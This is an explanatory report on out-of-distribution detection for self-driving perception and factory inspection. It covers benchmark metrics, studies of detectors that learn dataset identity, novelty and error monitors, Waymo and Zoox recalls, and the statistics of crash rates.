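An OOD detector is meant to flag objects that a car's network has no class for, such as a mattress in the lane. Researchers score these detectors by false alarms and missed objects, so a 20 percent improvement in detection is not the same as a 20 percent cut in recognition errors.

### From scores to alarms

Many detectors reuse the output of the network that recognises objects. For each pixel, the network calculates a score for every class, called a *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A simple measure of unfamiliarity is

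u = 1 − (highest class probability)

The score u is one minus the highest class probability, so a pixel with a 97 percent probability of being "car" gets u = 0.03. A pixel on a mattress might get 40 percent for "road" and 35 percent for "car", giving u = 0.6. Networks sometimes give an unfamiliar object a high probability of belonging to a familiar class, so other detectors use the highest logit instead of the highest probability, or measure how far the network's internal features are from those of the training classes. Detectors for whole images work the same way but give one score per image.

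The developer chooses a threshold, and the system raises an alarm wherever the score exceeds it. As in the medical tests, AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds. Here it is the probability that a random unfamiliar example scores higher than a random familiar one. A car has to run at one threshold, so researchers also report the false-positive rate at 95 percent detection, or *FPR95*. They set the threshold so that the detector flags 95 percent of unfamiliar examples, then measure the share of familiar examples it wrongly flags.

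Suppose a camera takes ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, and almost none show anything unfamiliar. Cutting FPR95 from 10 to 8 percent reduces false alarms from 3,600 to 2,880 an hour, which is almost five minutes of footage. The detector still misses one unfamiliar object in twenty, because the metric fixes the detection rate at 95 percent. The developer could instead accept the original 3,600 false alarms and lower the threshold to catch more objects, but FPR95 does not measure how many more.

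In some papers, FPR95 means the reverse, the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold lets 95 percent of familiar images pass. False alarms then stay at 5 percent, or 1,800 an hour in this example, and a 20 percent reduction in FPR95 means 20 percent fewer missed objects.

Neither version shows the detector's *precision*, the share of its alarms that are correct. If 36 of the 36,000 frames contain an unfamiliar object, a detector with an FPR95 of 8 percent catches about 34 of them, but only about one in 85 of its alarms is correct. Road benchmarks usually report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which averages precision over all detection rates.

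### Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan

Two public benchmarks test whether a detector can mark unfamiliar objects in street scenes pixel by pixel. Fishyscapes has one part with objects pasted into Cityscapes images and another with real photographs from Lost and Found, a dataset in which researchers placed objects on roads. SegmentMeIfYouCan contains only real photographs. Its RoadAnomaly21 set shows unusual things anywhere in the image, while RoadObstacle21 shows obstacles ahead of the car and scores detectors only on the drivable area.

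| Test set | Scenes | Different objects | Unfamiliar share of all pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes, Lost and Found (validation) | 12 | 7 | 0.23% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 26 | 13.83% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 8 | 31 | 0.12% |

RoadObstacle21 has 327 images, but they come from only eight scenes, or about 40 per scene. As with the ten slides of the Camelyon17 test, the images are far from independent, so a method can gain a lot by happening to suit two of the road surfaces. AUPR is also hard to compare between RoadObstacle21 and RoadAnomaly21. Unfamiliar pixels are much rarer in RoadObstacle21, so random guessing would score about 0.3 percent there, compared with about 14 percent on RoadAnomaly21.

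Scores have risen considerably. On the Lost and Found validation images, the highest-probability score reaches an AUPR of 4.6 percent, and Mask2Anomaly, a method from 2023, reaches 69.4 percent. On images with pasted objects, they score 19.1 and 90.5 percent. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an AUPR of 92.83 percent and an FPR95 of 2.89 percent on RoadAnomaly21, about the same as the earlier method Maskomaly. On RoadObstacle21, the new method's AUPR is 4.68 points higher than Maskomaly's and its FPR95 is 2.43 points lower. The new method needs no retraining, but a method that learns from example images of unfamiliar objects had the best overall results in that comparison.

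These scores are calculated over pixels, but a car has to react to objects. In an image with a million familiar pixels, an FPR95 of 2.89 percent means 28,900 wrongly flagged pixels, about the area of 29 average obstacles in RoadObstacle21. Those pixels could form a harmless fringe around parked cars or a false obstacle in the lane.

One large animal close to the camera can cover more pixels than a dozen distant ones, so a detector can score well on pixels by finding the large objects. SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore also has an object-level score, F1, which counts an object as found only if the flagged region overlaps it sufficiently, and penalises both missed objects and false regions. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports F1 scores of 48.7 percent on RoadAnomaly21 and 70.1 percent on RoadObstacle21, where Mask2Anomaly had 69.8. The 48.7 percent is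 below the pixel-level score of 92.83 percent, as expected, but the two come from different methods, so the difference is only a rough guide.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the novelty

Developers need examples of unfamiliar images to tune a detector, and benchmarks supply them. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, examined whether detectors tuned on such examples learn to recognise novelty in general or only the dataset the examples came from. They used general image data rather than road scenes. They tested 11 public ImageNet models and six network designs trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The unfamiliar images came from five other datasets for ImageNet and six for CIFAR-100.

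Lee and Kang fitted every detector in two ways and tested it on the same images each time. The usual procedure was to fit it on half of an unfamiliar dataset and test it on the other half. This can reveal whether a detector has memorised individual images, but not whether it has learned what the dataset looks like. The stricter procedure was to fit it only on the other unfamiliar datasets. This is closer to driving, since developers cannot collect examples of every object the car will meet.

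The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each detector missed when 95 percent of familiar images passed.

| Detector | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, new source | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, a score with nothing to fit | 41.7% | 41.7% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| One constant, chosen on a designated validation set | 41.3% | 40.8% | 73.4% | 73.2% |
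| Linear combination of 13 summary measures | 33.0% | 38.8% | 63.9% | 74.6% |
| Linear combination of all the network's features | 5.0% | 35.3% | 26.2% | 79.8% |

On ImageNet, the detector with 13 measures appears to miss 21 percent fewer unfamiliar images than VarRatio. When the images come from a new source, it misses only 7 percent fewer, and on CIFAR-100 it misses 3 percent more. The detector that uses all features appears to remove 88 percent of the misses on ImageNet, but on a new source it removes 15 percent, which is still a real improvement. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of detector does worse than VarRatio on new sources.

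A control experiment points to the cause. Detectors of this kind calculate the distance between an image's features and the average features of each class. Lee and Kang gave one detector these distances in class order and another the same distances sorted by size, which hides the class each belongs to. On ImageNet, the gap in AUROC between the usual and the stricter test was 8.3 points with class order and 3.1 without it. On CIFAR-100, the gap was 16.8 points with class order and 6.8 without it. A detector given the class order might learn, for example, that photographs of textures tend to resemble honeycombs, which helps it recognise more texture photographs but not an unfamiliar animal.

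For linear detectors, Lee and Kang derive a formula for the separation between familiar and unfamiliar images that disappears on a new source:

lost separation = ‖Δ‖ × (1 − cos θ)

Δ is the shift from the average familiar image to the average image in the tested dataset, measured in the detector's feature space, and ‖Δ‖ is its length. θ is the angle between this shift and the average shift of the other unfamiliar datasets. The detector loses no separation if all unfamiliar images differ from familiar ones in the same direction, where cos θ is 1, and loses all of it if the tested dataset's shift is at right angles to the others. The average cosine was 0.91 for detectors without class order and 0.42 for those with it. Over 274 combinations of detector input and ImageNet network, the predicted and measured losses had a rank correlation of 0.973, so a developer can estimate the loss from the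 fitting data.

Making the detector larger did not improve its performance on new sources. When Lee and Kang increased its parameters from 13 to about 540,000, AUROC rose in the usual test but fell slightly in the stricter one. Fitting the detector on more varied examples helped. With class order, the gap on ImageNet shrank from 13.7 points when they fitted the detector on one other dataset to 8.3 with four, and it was still shrinking.

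The study covers two benchmarks and two kinds of fitted detector, and it can't show how much of a road detector's gain would remain on outliers from a different source. Road methods that learn from example outliers could have the same weakness. Developers could check this, for instance, by fitting a detector on pasted objects and testing it on real obstacles from a different collection.

### Rankings that change with the images

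A detector's rank can also depend on the benchmark even if the detector was never fitted on unfamiliar images. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors on 17 sets of familiar images, again general ones such as birds, satellite pictures and sketches. The detectors use CLIP, which compares an image with the names of the familiar classes. MaxLogit uses the strength of the best match, and MCM does the same after converting the matches into probabilities. Mahalanobis measures the distance to the familiar images in feature space. NegLabel also compares the image with thousands of other words from WordNet, a dictionary database. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar at a threshold that accepted 95 percent of the familiar ones.

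| Familiar images | MaxLogit | MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75% | 61% | 96% | 47% |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 2% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| Satellite pictures (EuroSAT) | 61% | 98% | 0% | 38% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65% | 83% | 39% | 89% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 24% | 32% | 0% | 70% |
| Average of 16 datasets | 51.3% | 55.8% | 34.9% | 36.5% |

Each of the seven detectors missed more than 80 percent of unfamiliar images on at least one dataset. NegLabel was the best of the seven on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-100. Mahalanobis had the lowest average miss rate but missed almost all unfamiliar images on ImageNet. The average leaves out a set of textures because the unfamiliar images used to test it included textures from the same collection.

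De la Jara and colleagues explain the reversals by distinguishing two kinds of evidence. *Level* is how well the image matches its best class, and *sharpness* is how far that match stands out from the others. MCM discards level, because adding the same amount to every match leaves the probabilities unchanged. Sharpness works well on ImageNet, where a familiar photograph typically matches one of the 1,000 class names much better than the rest. On the bird images, all the class names are birds, and level separates birds from other things almost perfectly. NegLabel's performance depends on whether its extra words describe the unfamiliar images, and it selected nearly the same words regardless of what the familiar images were.

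The best detector can also depend on the network. Replacing CLIP with two similar models changed which of five simple detectors performed best in 7 of 13 groups of datasets. A carmaker that updates its recognition network therefore needs to test the detector again, even if the roads and the detector's formula stay the same.

Test images can be wrongly labelled as unfamiliar. An older, widely used pool of unfamiliar images for ImageNet combines four collections, including Places. De la Jara and colleagues found that a photograph of an igloo in Places is the same picture as one in ImageNet's validation set, saved with slightly different compression. A detector that correctly treats it as familiar loses points. One duplicate hardly affects a score, but many more images in the pool resemble ImageNet's. When the researchers set a similarity threshold that kept 95 percent of ImageNet images, between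 93.7 and 99.3 percent of the images in the four collections also passed. Those images look much like ImageNet photographs but are not necessarily duplicates. The researchers used a newer pool in their own tests, but many of their 17 datasets share the newer pool, and some of its images may also show familiar classes.

The proposed remedy is a guard that ranks each image three ways, by the original detector's score, by level and by sharpness, and uses the worst rank. It lowered MCM's average miss rate from 42.6 to 30.5 percent, a relative reduction of 28 percent. The guard was developed on smaller versions of the same five tasks. The average miss rate also fell with the two other models, but five of the ten individual results got worse.

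### Should a monitor look for novelty or for errors?

A detector that ranks first on every kind of image might still be the wrong safeguard. Hodge and colleagues argue that autonomous systems need OOD detection during operation because the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe, holds only under the conditions its developers assumed. Developers cannot list everything a car will encounter, so the car needs a way to detect when those assumptions no longer hold. It can then hand over to a person or switch to a simpler, safer mode. Monitoring over longer periods can also reveal slow changes and show that the network needs retraining.

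*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that a monitor should reject the network's wrong answers, whether or not the input is new. The researchers simulated a perfect novelty detector in 54 tests with photographs and digits, and measured how many of the network's errors it would catch. In most of the 18 tests with new classes, it missed more than 7 percent of the errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the novel images showed familiar classes with changed brightness or blur, and it rejected many images that the network had classified correctly. The ranking of six real monitors also depended on whether the researchers scored them on detecting novel images or errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same goal, partly because novelty, unlike error, has no clear definition.

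For a mattress on the road, detecting an unfamiliar input and detecting the network's error are the same task, since any familiar label is wrong. The tasks differ for a familiar car in unfamiliar snow, which the network may still recognise, and for an ordinary pedestrian it misses. Hodge and colleagues agree that an unfamiliar situation is not necessarily unsafe, and they criticise researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. The remaining disagreement is about how to handle inputs unlike any the developers had. Developers can check an error monitor against labelled mistakes, but it often relies on signals from the same network that is failing.

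*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The novelty monitor checked four properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of edges. The error monitor checked whether the network's internal values lay within the range seen in correct detections. The paper tested both on 2,212 computer-generated images, first unaltered and then with synthetic corruptions. All figures are shares of all images.

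| Images | Network wrong | Errors caught by novelty monitor | Correct results it rejected | Errors caught by error monitor | Correct results it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.2% | 4.1% | 15.0% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 19.9% | 58.7% | 5.7% | 8.6% |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

On unaltered images, the error monitor caught about as many errors as the novelty monitor and rejected fewer than half as many correct results. In strong noise, the error monitor missed most errors, while the novelty monitor rejected every image. In fog, the novelty monitor caught most errors but also rejected most correct detections.

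Dario and colleagues recommend using both monitors, along with a third that checks whether the aircraft is within its planned approach. On unaltered images, the three together caught 48 percent of the errors but also rejected 39 percent of the correct results, which the researchers consider too many for a safety-critical system. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the principle, so better ones may reject fewer correct results.

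### The risk-coverage curve

Testers can compare both kinds of monitor by plotting risk against coverage. As in eye screening, coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and *risk* is the error rate among those answers. To draw the curve, testers sort the inputs by the monitor's score, reject the most suspicious ones first, and calculate the risk at each step. A useful monitor lowers the risk quickly while coverage is still high, whereas rejecting inputs at random leaves the risk unchanged.

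In a hypothetical example, a network processes 10,000 images. It is wrong on 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones and on all 100 that show an unfamiliar object, so the risk without a monitor is 5.95 percent. Two monitors each reject 500 images, which gives both a coverage of 95 percent. The novelty monitor rejects all 100 unfamiliar images and 400 familiar ones, on which the network has its usual error rate of 5 percent. The error monitor rejects 40 unfamiliar images, 300 familiar ones that the network got wrong and 160 familiar ones that it got right.

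| Monitor | Familiar errors accepted | Unfamiliar objects accepted | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty monitor | 475 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Error monitor | 195 | 60 | 2.7% |

The error monitor nearly halves the risk compared with the novelty monitor, but it fails to flag 60 unfamiliar objects. If missing one of them is more than about 4.7 times as harmful as an ordinary error, the novelty monitor is the safer choice. The standard curve counts all errors equally, so developers need to weight errors by harm or draw separate curves for unfamiliar and familiar objects.

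*Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) uses the curve to connect detectors with the safety requirements carmakers must meet. ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, predates the wide use of neural networks. For the most demanding class of hazard, about two thirds of its software techniques either do not apply to machine learning or need adapting. A safety engineer can set a maximum risk for the perception component and read from the curve how often it must reject an input. Henriksson applied this approach to public driving datasets and concluded that outlier detection is a useful safety measure.

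In the example with ten frames a second, cutting false alarms from 10 to 8 percent raises coverage from about 90 to 92 percent. The car can use its camera for an extra 72 seconds of every hour, but it still misses as many unfamiliar objects as before. If the network often makes mistakes on the frames that the detector no longer rejects, the risk goes up.

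## Robotaxi fleets: what recalls and crash rates show about perception gains

Robotaxi fleets encounter whatever is on the road, including situations that researchers did not choose for a benchmark. Some of their failures become public through recalls. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report the defect, the events that revealed it and the remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually new software or a limit on where the cars may drive.

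Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, filed at least four recalls between May and November 2026. In June it claimed a 13-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, over more than 170 million miles, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Both records can be accurate, because crash rates average over all driving and recalls often concern one rare condition.

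### The recalls of 2026

On 20 April an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim remedy, it kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles and followed 13 freeway events, which Waymo lists in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to improve how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane, and Waymo restricted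 freeway driving again.

In July, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled its software because smoke might confuse its vehicles (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). NHTSA had recently called on the industry to improve how its cars respond in emergencies.

Waymo filed two more recalls in November, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that one followed eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, something then briefly blocked the officer from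 view, and a collision followed.

| Condition | Recall | What happened | Where the failure lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | Waymo, May | The car detected the water and slowed, but did not stop | Planning |
| Closed freeway, Phoenix | Waymo, June | The cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs | Perception |
| Closed freeway lanes, Bay Area | Waymo, June | The cars drove between cones | Perception, planning or both |
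| Smoke | Zoox, July | Smoke might confuse the vehicles | Unclear |
| Closed freeway lanes | Waymo, November | The cars entered closed lanes | Unclear |
| Police hand signals | Waymo, November | The car lost sight of an officer it had been following | Blocked view, and probably interpretation |

### Failures to see and failures to act

The flooded road is the clearest case of a failure that better perception would not have prevented. The car detected the hazard, which would count as correct in an image test, but its decision to continue was wrong.

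The Bay Area events are harder to classify. Waymo told NHTSA that the driving system was wrongly prioritising other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". If a car recognised that the lane was closed but entered it to avoid something else, the fault was in planning; if it mistook the lane for an open one, the fault was in perception. Because of the "and/or", the seven events could divide between these causes in any proportion. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* says the software repeatedly failed to recognise closures and construction zones in both states, which is more definite than Waymo's account of the California events.

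How much a perception gain could have helped depends on how many of the 13 events came from recognition failures. A network that cut such failures by 20 percent would have prevented an average of 1.2 events (9 percent) if only the six Phoenix events came from them, and 2.6 (20 percent) if all 13 did.

To follow an officer's hand signals, the car has to see the officer, understand the gesture and remember the instruction when a truck or another person blocks the view. An error rate measured on single images covers at most the first two steps, because even a perfect detector can't find an officer who is hidden in the image.

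A similar problem arose in November, when a Waymo car tried to pass a rolling roadblock and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California police sometimes use these roadblocks to slow freeway traffic, weaving patrol cars with flashing lights across all the lanes. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan sees this as a failure to interpret a novel situation and argues that driving depends on social signals as well as rules. Every object in the scene was familiar, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar objects might not have flagged anything. The published accounts do not establish what the car had recognised before it tried to pass.

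### Did the November failures happen after the June fix?

Waymo began installing the June remedy on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. By 29 June every recalled vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software, according to the amended version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted on 2 July. The first incidents behind the November recall came three months later, so any fifth-generation Waymo involved in them almost certainly had the new software.

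The June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, the only one that could then drive on freeways without a human driver. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* noted that the new sixth-generation vans should not be affected. The November recall covers both generations, and Rivers does not report which one each incident involved. Any sixth-generation vans in those incidents may have had the same software improvements, but the June filing does not establish that.

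The fix also included many changes outside perception. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved the response to emergency vehicles, changed how it kept cars away from planned closures, and gave remote staff more ways to help. Even if the incidents had stopped, only further tests could have shown that better recognition was the reason.

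It is unclear whether the fix had any effect. If the fleet had driven the same number of freeway miles before and after it, the change from 13 events to 11 would be a 15 percent fall, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about two thirds to a doubling. The mileage was probably not equal, so these figures are only an illustration. The recurrence proves that the fix was incomplete, but some incursions would also have recurred if it had prevented half of them.

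Philip Koopman, who works on self-driving car safety, objected in June in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo kept operating after quick fixes that then failed. He counted three such cases, involving flooded roads, stopped school buses and construction zones. He doubts that a company can track every hazard closely enough to keep its cars away from it, and asks why anyone should trust the next fix. The November incidents strengthen this criticism because they followed a formal recall remedy, not just a temporary restriction.

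The school-bus case was similar. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo acknowledged that cars stopped or stopping for a school bus could drive on while its lights were still flashing. The cars had evidently responded to the bus at first, so the fault was probably in how long they waited. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix in November 2026, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

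When criticized over its safety record, Waymo says its cars outperform comparable human drivers and greatly reduce injury crashes. That doesn't address Koopman's question, because a fleet can be safer than human drivers overall while its developers repeatedly misjudge whether they have fixed a particular fault.

In November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. Stopping eliminates freeway incursions without any change in perception, much as an eye-screening system can lower its error rate by rejecting difficult photographs. A comparison of incident rates before and after a remedy therefore has to account for how often the cars still encountered the conditions in which the incidents occurred.

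### Tesla and reduced visibility

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla is more directly about perception. In October 2024 the agency opened an inquiry into the company's "Full Self-Driving" software after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The software steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must supervise it. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall.

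The agency is examining whether the software detects that visibility is poor and responds appropriately. That task is closer to OOD detection than to ordinary recognition. Even if Tesla cut recognition errors in fog by 20 percent, the driver would still need a timely warning when the cameras could no longer see far enough.

Investigators also can't calculate an error rate from four crashes alone. They need to know how many miles the cars drove in such conditions with the software on, and how often drivers took over in time. An attentive driver can prevent a crash after the software has failed, so counting only crashes misses some failures. Robotaxis have no driver to do this, which makes their crash rates easier to interpret.

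### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The most detailed comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers driverless trips through January 2025. It compares crashes from Waymo's mandatory reports to NHTSA with human crashes for the same types of vehicle and road in the same areas.

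Waymo's rate was significantly lower than that of human drivers for crashes with any reported injury, crashes with an airbag deployment and crashes with suspected serious injuries. Among the 11 crash types compared, the largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96 percent less frequent (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent. No type was significantly more frequent, though the study could have missed a moderate increase in the rarest types.

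This is strong evidence that a system built on machine perception can do well on real streets. It doesn't show how much perception contributed, because Waymo's cars also differ from human drivers in their speed, reaction time and caution. The study also predates the freeway problem, since Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025.

The comparison depends on how well the human benchmark fits. People do not report every minor crash to the police, so researchers estimate the missing ones, and a high estimate makes the robotaxi look better. Serious crashes rarely go unreported, but there are fewer of them. The benchmark also includes drunk and tired drivers and older cars. That is appropriate for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace typical traffic, but Waymo's advantage over a sober driver in a new car would probably be smaller. Waymo employees wrote the study,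 which is a reason for outsiders to repeat it. Outsiders can check the crash reports, but they depend on the company for the mileage.

Large reductions in serious crashes are less precise than they sound because they rest on few crashes. If human drivers would have had 39 serious-injury crashes over the same miles and the robotaxis had three, the reduction would be 13-fold. One more robotaxi crash would make it 10-fold, and one fewer would make it nearly 20-fold. Even if the 39 were exact, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 4-fold to 63-fold. Rivers notes that by September Waymo was claiming 95 percent fewer serious crashes, a 20-fold reduction. With counts this small, the change from 13-fold to 20-fold could be chance. Either figure still implies far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have.

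### A low average and a repeated failure

A fleet's crash rate is an average of its rates in different conditions, weighted by how much it drives in each, so a rare condition hardly affects it. For example, a hypothetical fleet might drive 100 million miles, encounter 1,000 closed freeway lanes, and have 80 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 400.

| | Robotaxi fleet | Human drivers |
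|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes in 100 million miles | 80 | 400 |
| Closed lanes met | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of closed lanes entered | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Closed lanes entered | 20 | 0.1 |
| Injury crashes from these, at 1 per 200 entries | 0.1 | 0.0005 |

The robotaxis are 200 times more likely than people to enter a closed lane, yet their overall injury rate is 80 percent lower. If the company fixed the fault completely, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 80 to 79.9. That change is too small to detect in crash statistics, and a 20 percent fall in the fleet's total crash rate would not show whether the cars had become better at avoiding closed lanes.

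A regulator can still have good reason to act. The average gives no extra weight to a crash that kills several road workers, who did not choose to share a lane with a robotaxi. The lack of injuries so far is also weak evidence of safety. Waymo's two freeway recalls list 24 incursions with no reported injuries. If the incursions were independent, this would be consistent, at the 95 percent level, with an injury risk of up to 12 percent per incursion.

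### How many miles it takes to detect a 20 percent fall

Suppose a company installs better perception software and wants to know whether some kind of event, such as an injury crash, has become 20 percent less frequent. It counts n events over a certain mileage before the update and expects 0.8n over the same mileage afterwards. If the events are independent, they follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance of a count equals its average. The difference between the two counts then has

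average = 0.2n

standard deviation = √(n + 0.8n) = √(1.8n)

A test at the 5 percent level requires a difference of 1.96 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of passing it, the company needs an average difference 0.84 standard deviations larger, or 2.80 in all:

0.2n = 2.80 × √(1.8n)

n = 2.80² × 1.8 / 0.2² ≈ 353

Rounded up, this is about 354 events before the update and 283 after it. The mileage follows from how often the event occurs, and larger improvements need much less of it:

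| True fall in the rate | Events before and after | Miles on each side, one event per million miles | Miles on each side, one event per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 354 and 283 | 354 million | 35 billion |
| 50% | 48 and 24 | 48 million | 4.8 billion |
| 80% | 15 and 3 | 15 million | 1.5 billion |

The last row is approximate because the formula is less accurate for small counts. The table shows how Waymo can demonstrate a large advantage over human drivers yet be unable to measure a 20 percent gain from a software update. At one event per million miles, detecting that gain would take 354 million miles on each side of the comparison, about twice the 170 million that Waymo had driven in total by June 2026.

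The RAND study *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) made this argument widely known. Kalra and Paddock started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to establish, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher. Demonstrating a rate 20 percent lower would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph. The 11 billion miles is lower than the 35 billion in the table mainly because Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known, while a comparison of two software versions has chance variation in both counts.

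Fleets have since grown far beyond a hundred cars, which makes it practical to measure the rates of common events but not of deaths. If 4,488 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 354 million miles in about 19 months and 35 billion in about 158 years. At the average US death rate, Waymo's first 170 million miles would have produced about two deaths. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have a 16 percent chance of having no deaths over that distance.

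Even a 19-month count would mix many software versions, since Waymo updated its entire freeway fleet in two weeks in June. The routes also change. TNW reported that the company planned to expand to more than 20 cities in 2026, including London and Tokyo. A change in the crash rate after an update could therefore come from easier or harder streets.

The calculation also assumes that events are independent, and Waymo's freeway incursions were not. The 13 events behind the June recall fell on three days, which had one, five and seven events. If the events on each day shared a cause, the variance of the total is about (1² + 5² + 7²)/13, or 5.8 times that of independent events. The company would then need roughly 2,000 events before the update instead of 354. Three days are too few for a reliable estimate, but counting each car separately overstates the evidence when one badly marked closure can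 mislead seven cars.

### Counting incidents and encounters

Developers can learn faster from incidents that precede crashes, such as entering a closed lane, because they are more frequent. The rate of these entries is better measured per closure encountered than per mile driven, because extra miles on open roads would lower the per-mile rate even if the cars handled closures no better. Suppose a fleet enters 2 percent of closed lanes and an update lowers this to 1.6 percent. Detecting the change with 80 percent power takes about 17,300 closures with each version, which is still a lot.

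Replaying the same recorded closures through both versions is even more efficient. If the update corrects a fifth of the old failures and adds no new ones, the versions differ on one closure in 250. Six differences, all favouring the new version, are statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and 2,000 closures give about an 80 percent chance of finding at least six. If the update also causes new failures, the test needs more closures.

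Recordings can establish whether the new version recognises a closure, but testing how it changes the car's driving requires closed-loop simulation or a test track. The result also applies only to the kinds of closure in the recordings. A set of recordings from the 13 events in the June filing would include missed ramp signs and lanes marked off by cones, but no police cars weaving across a freeway to hold back traffic.

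## Factory inspection and robot arms under changed lighting, cameras and placement

Factories have far more control over what their cameras see than road fleets do, but lamps still age, cameras shift and products change. Researchers have recently made the standard tests harder for finding product defects and for moving objects with a robot arm. Scores that had been close to 100 percent fell sharply on both tasks.

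### Defect detectors trained on good parts only

Engineers on a new production line have few pictures of bad parts and can't foresee every defect. Developers therefore often train defect detectors only on images of good parts, as Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Benchmarks to Reality*. The detector then flags anything that looks different from those images.

In one common design, a pretrained network converts each small patch of the good images into features, which the system stores in a *memory bank*. For a new part, the system measures how far each patch's features are from the nearest stored ones and flags patches where this distance exceeds a threshold. Another design trains a network to reconstruct the features of good parts. The network reconstructs defects poorly, so a large mismatch indicates where they are.

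Both designs are forms of OOD detection. The detector should flag a new kind of scratch but accept a good part under a new lamp, although both differ from the training images. If it can't distinguish the two, a change of lamp or camera angle makes the plant reject good parts.

### Near-perfect scores on MVTec AD

The best-known test is MVTec AD, which has over 5,000 images of fifteen kinds of object and surface, according to its publisher, the machine-vision company MVTec. In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) retrained a reconstruction method from 2025. It gave the defective part a higher score than the good one in 99.67 percent of pairs, a measure called AUROC, averaged over the fifteen categories. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) reports 98.7 percent for another method using only eight images of good parts per category.

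At this level, a further 20 percent reduction in error means little, because correcting the ranking of one image could produce it. The reduction would lower the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 0.33 to 0.26 percent, or by 0.066 points. The test has an average of 115 images per category. If 85 of them show defects, one defective part that ranks below every good one accounts for 1.2 percent of the pairs in its category, and for 0.078 points of the fifteen-category average.

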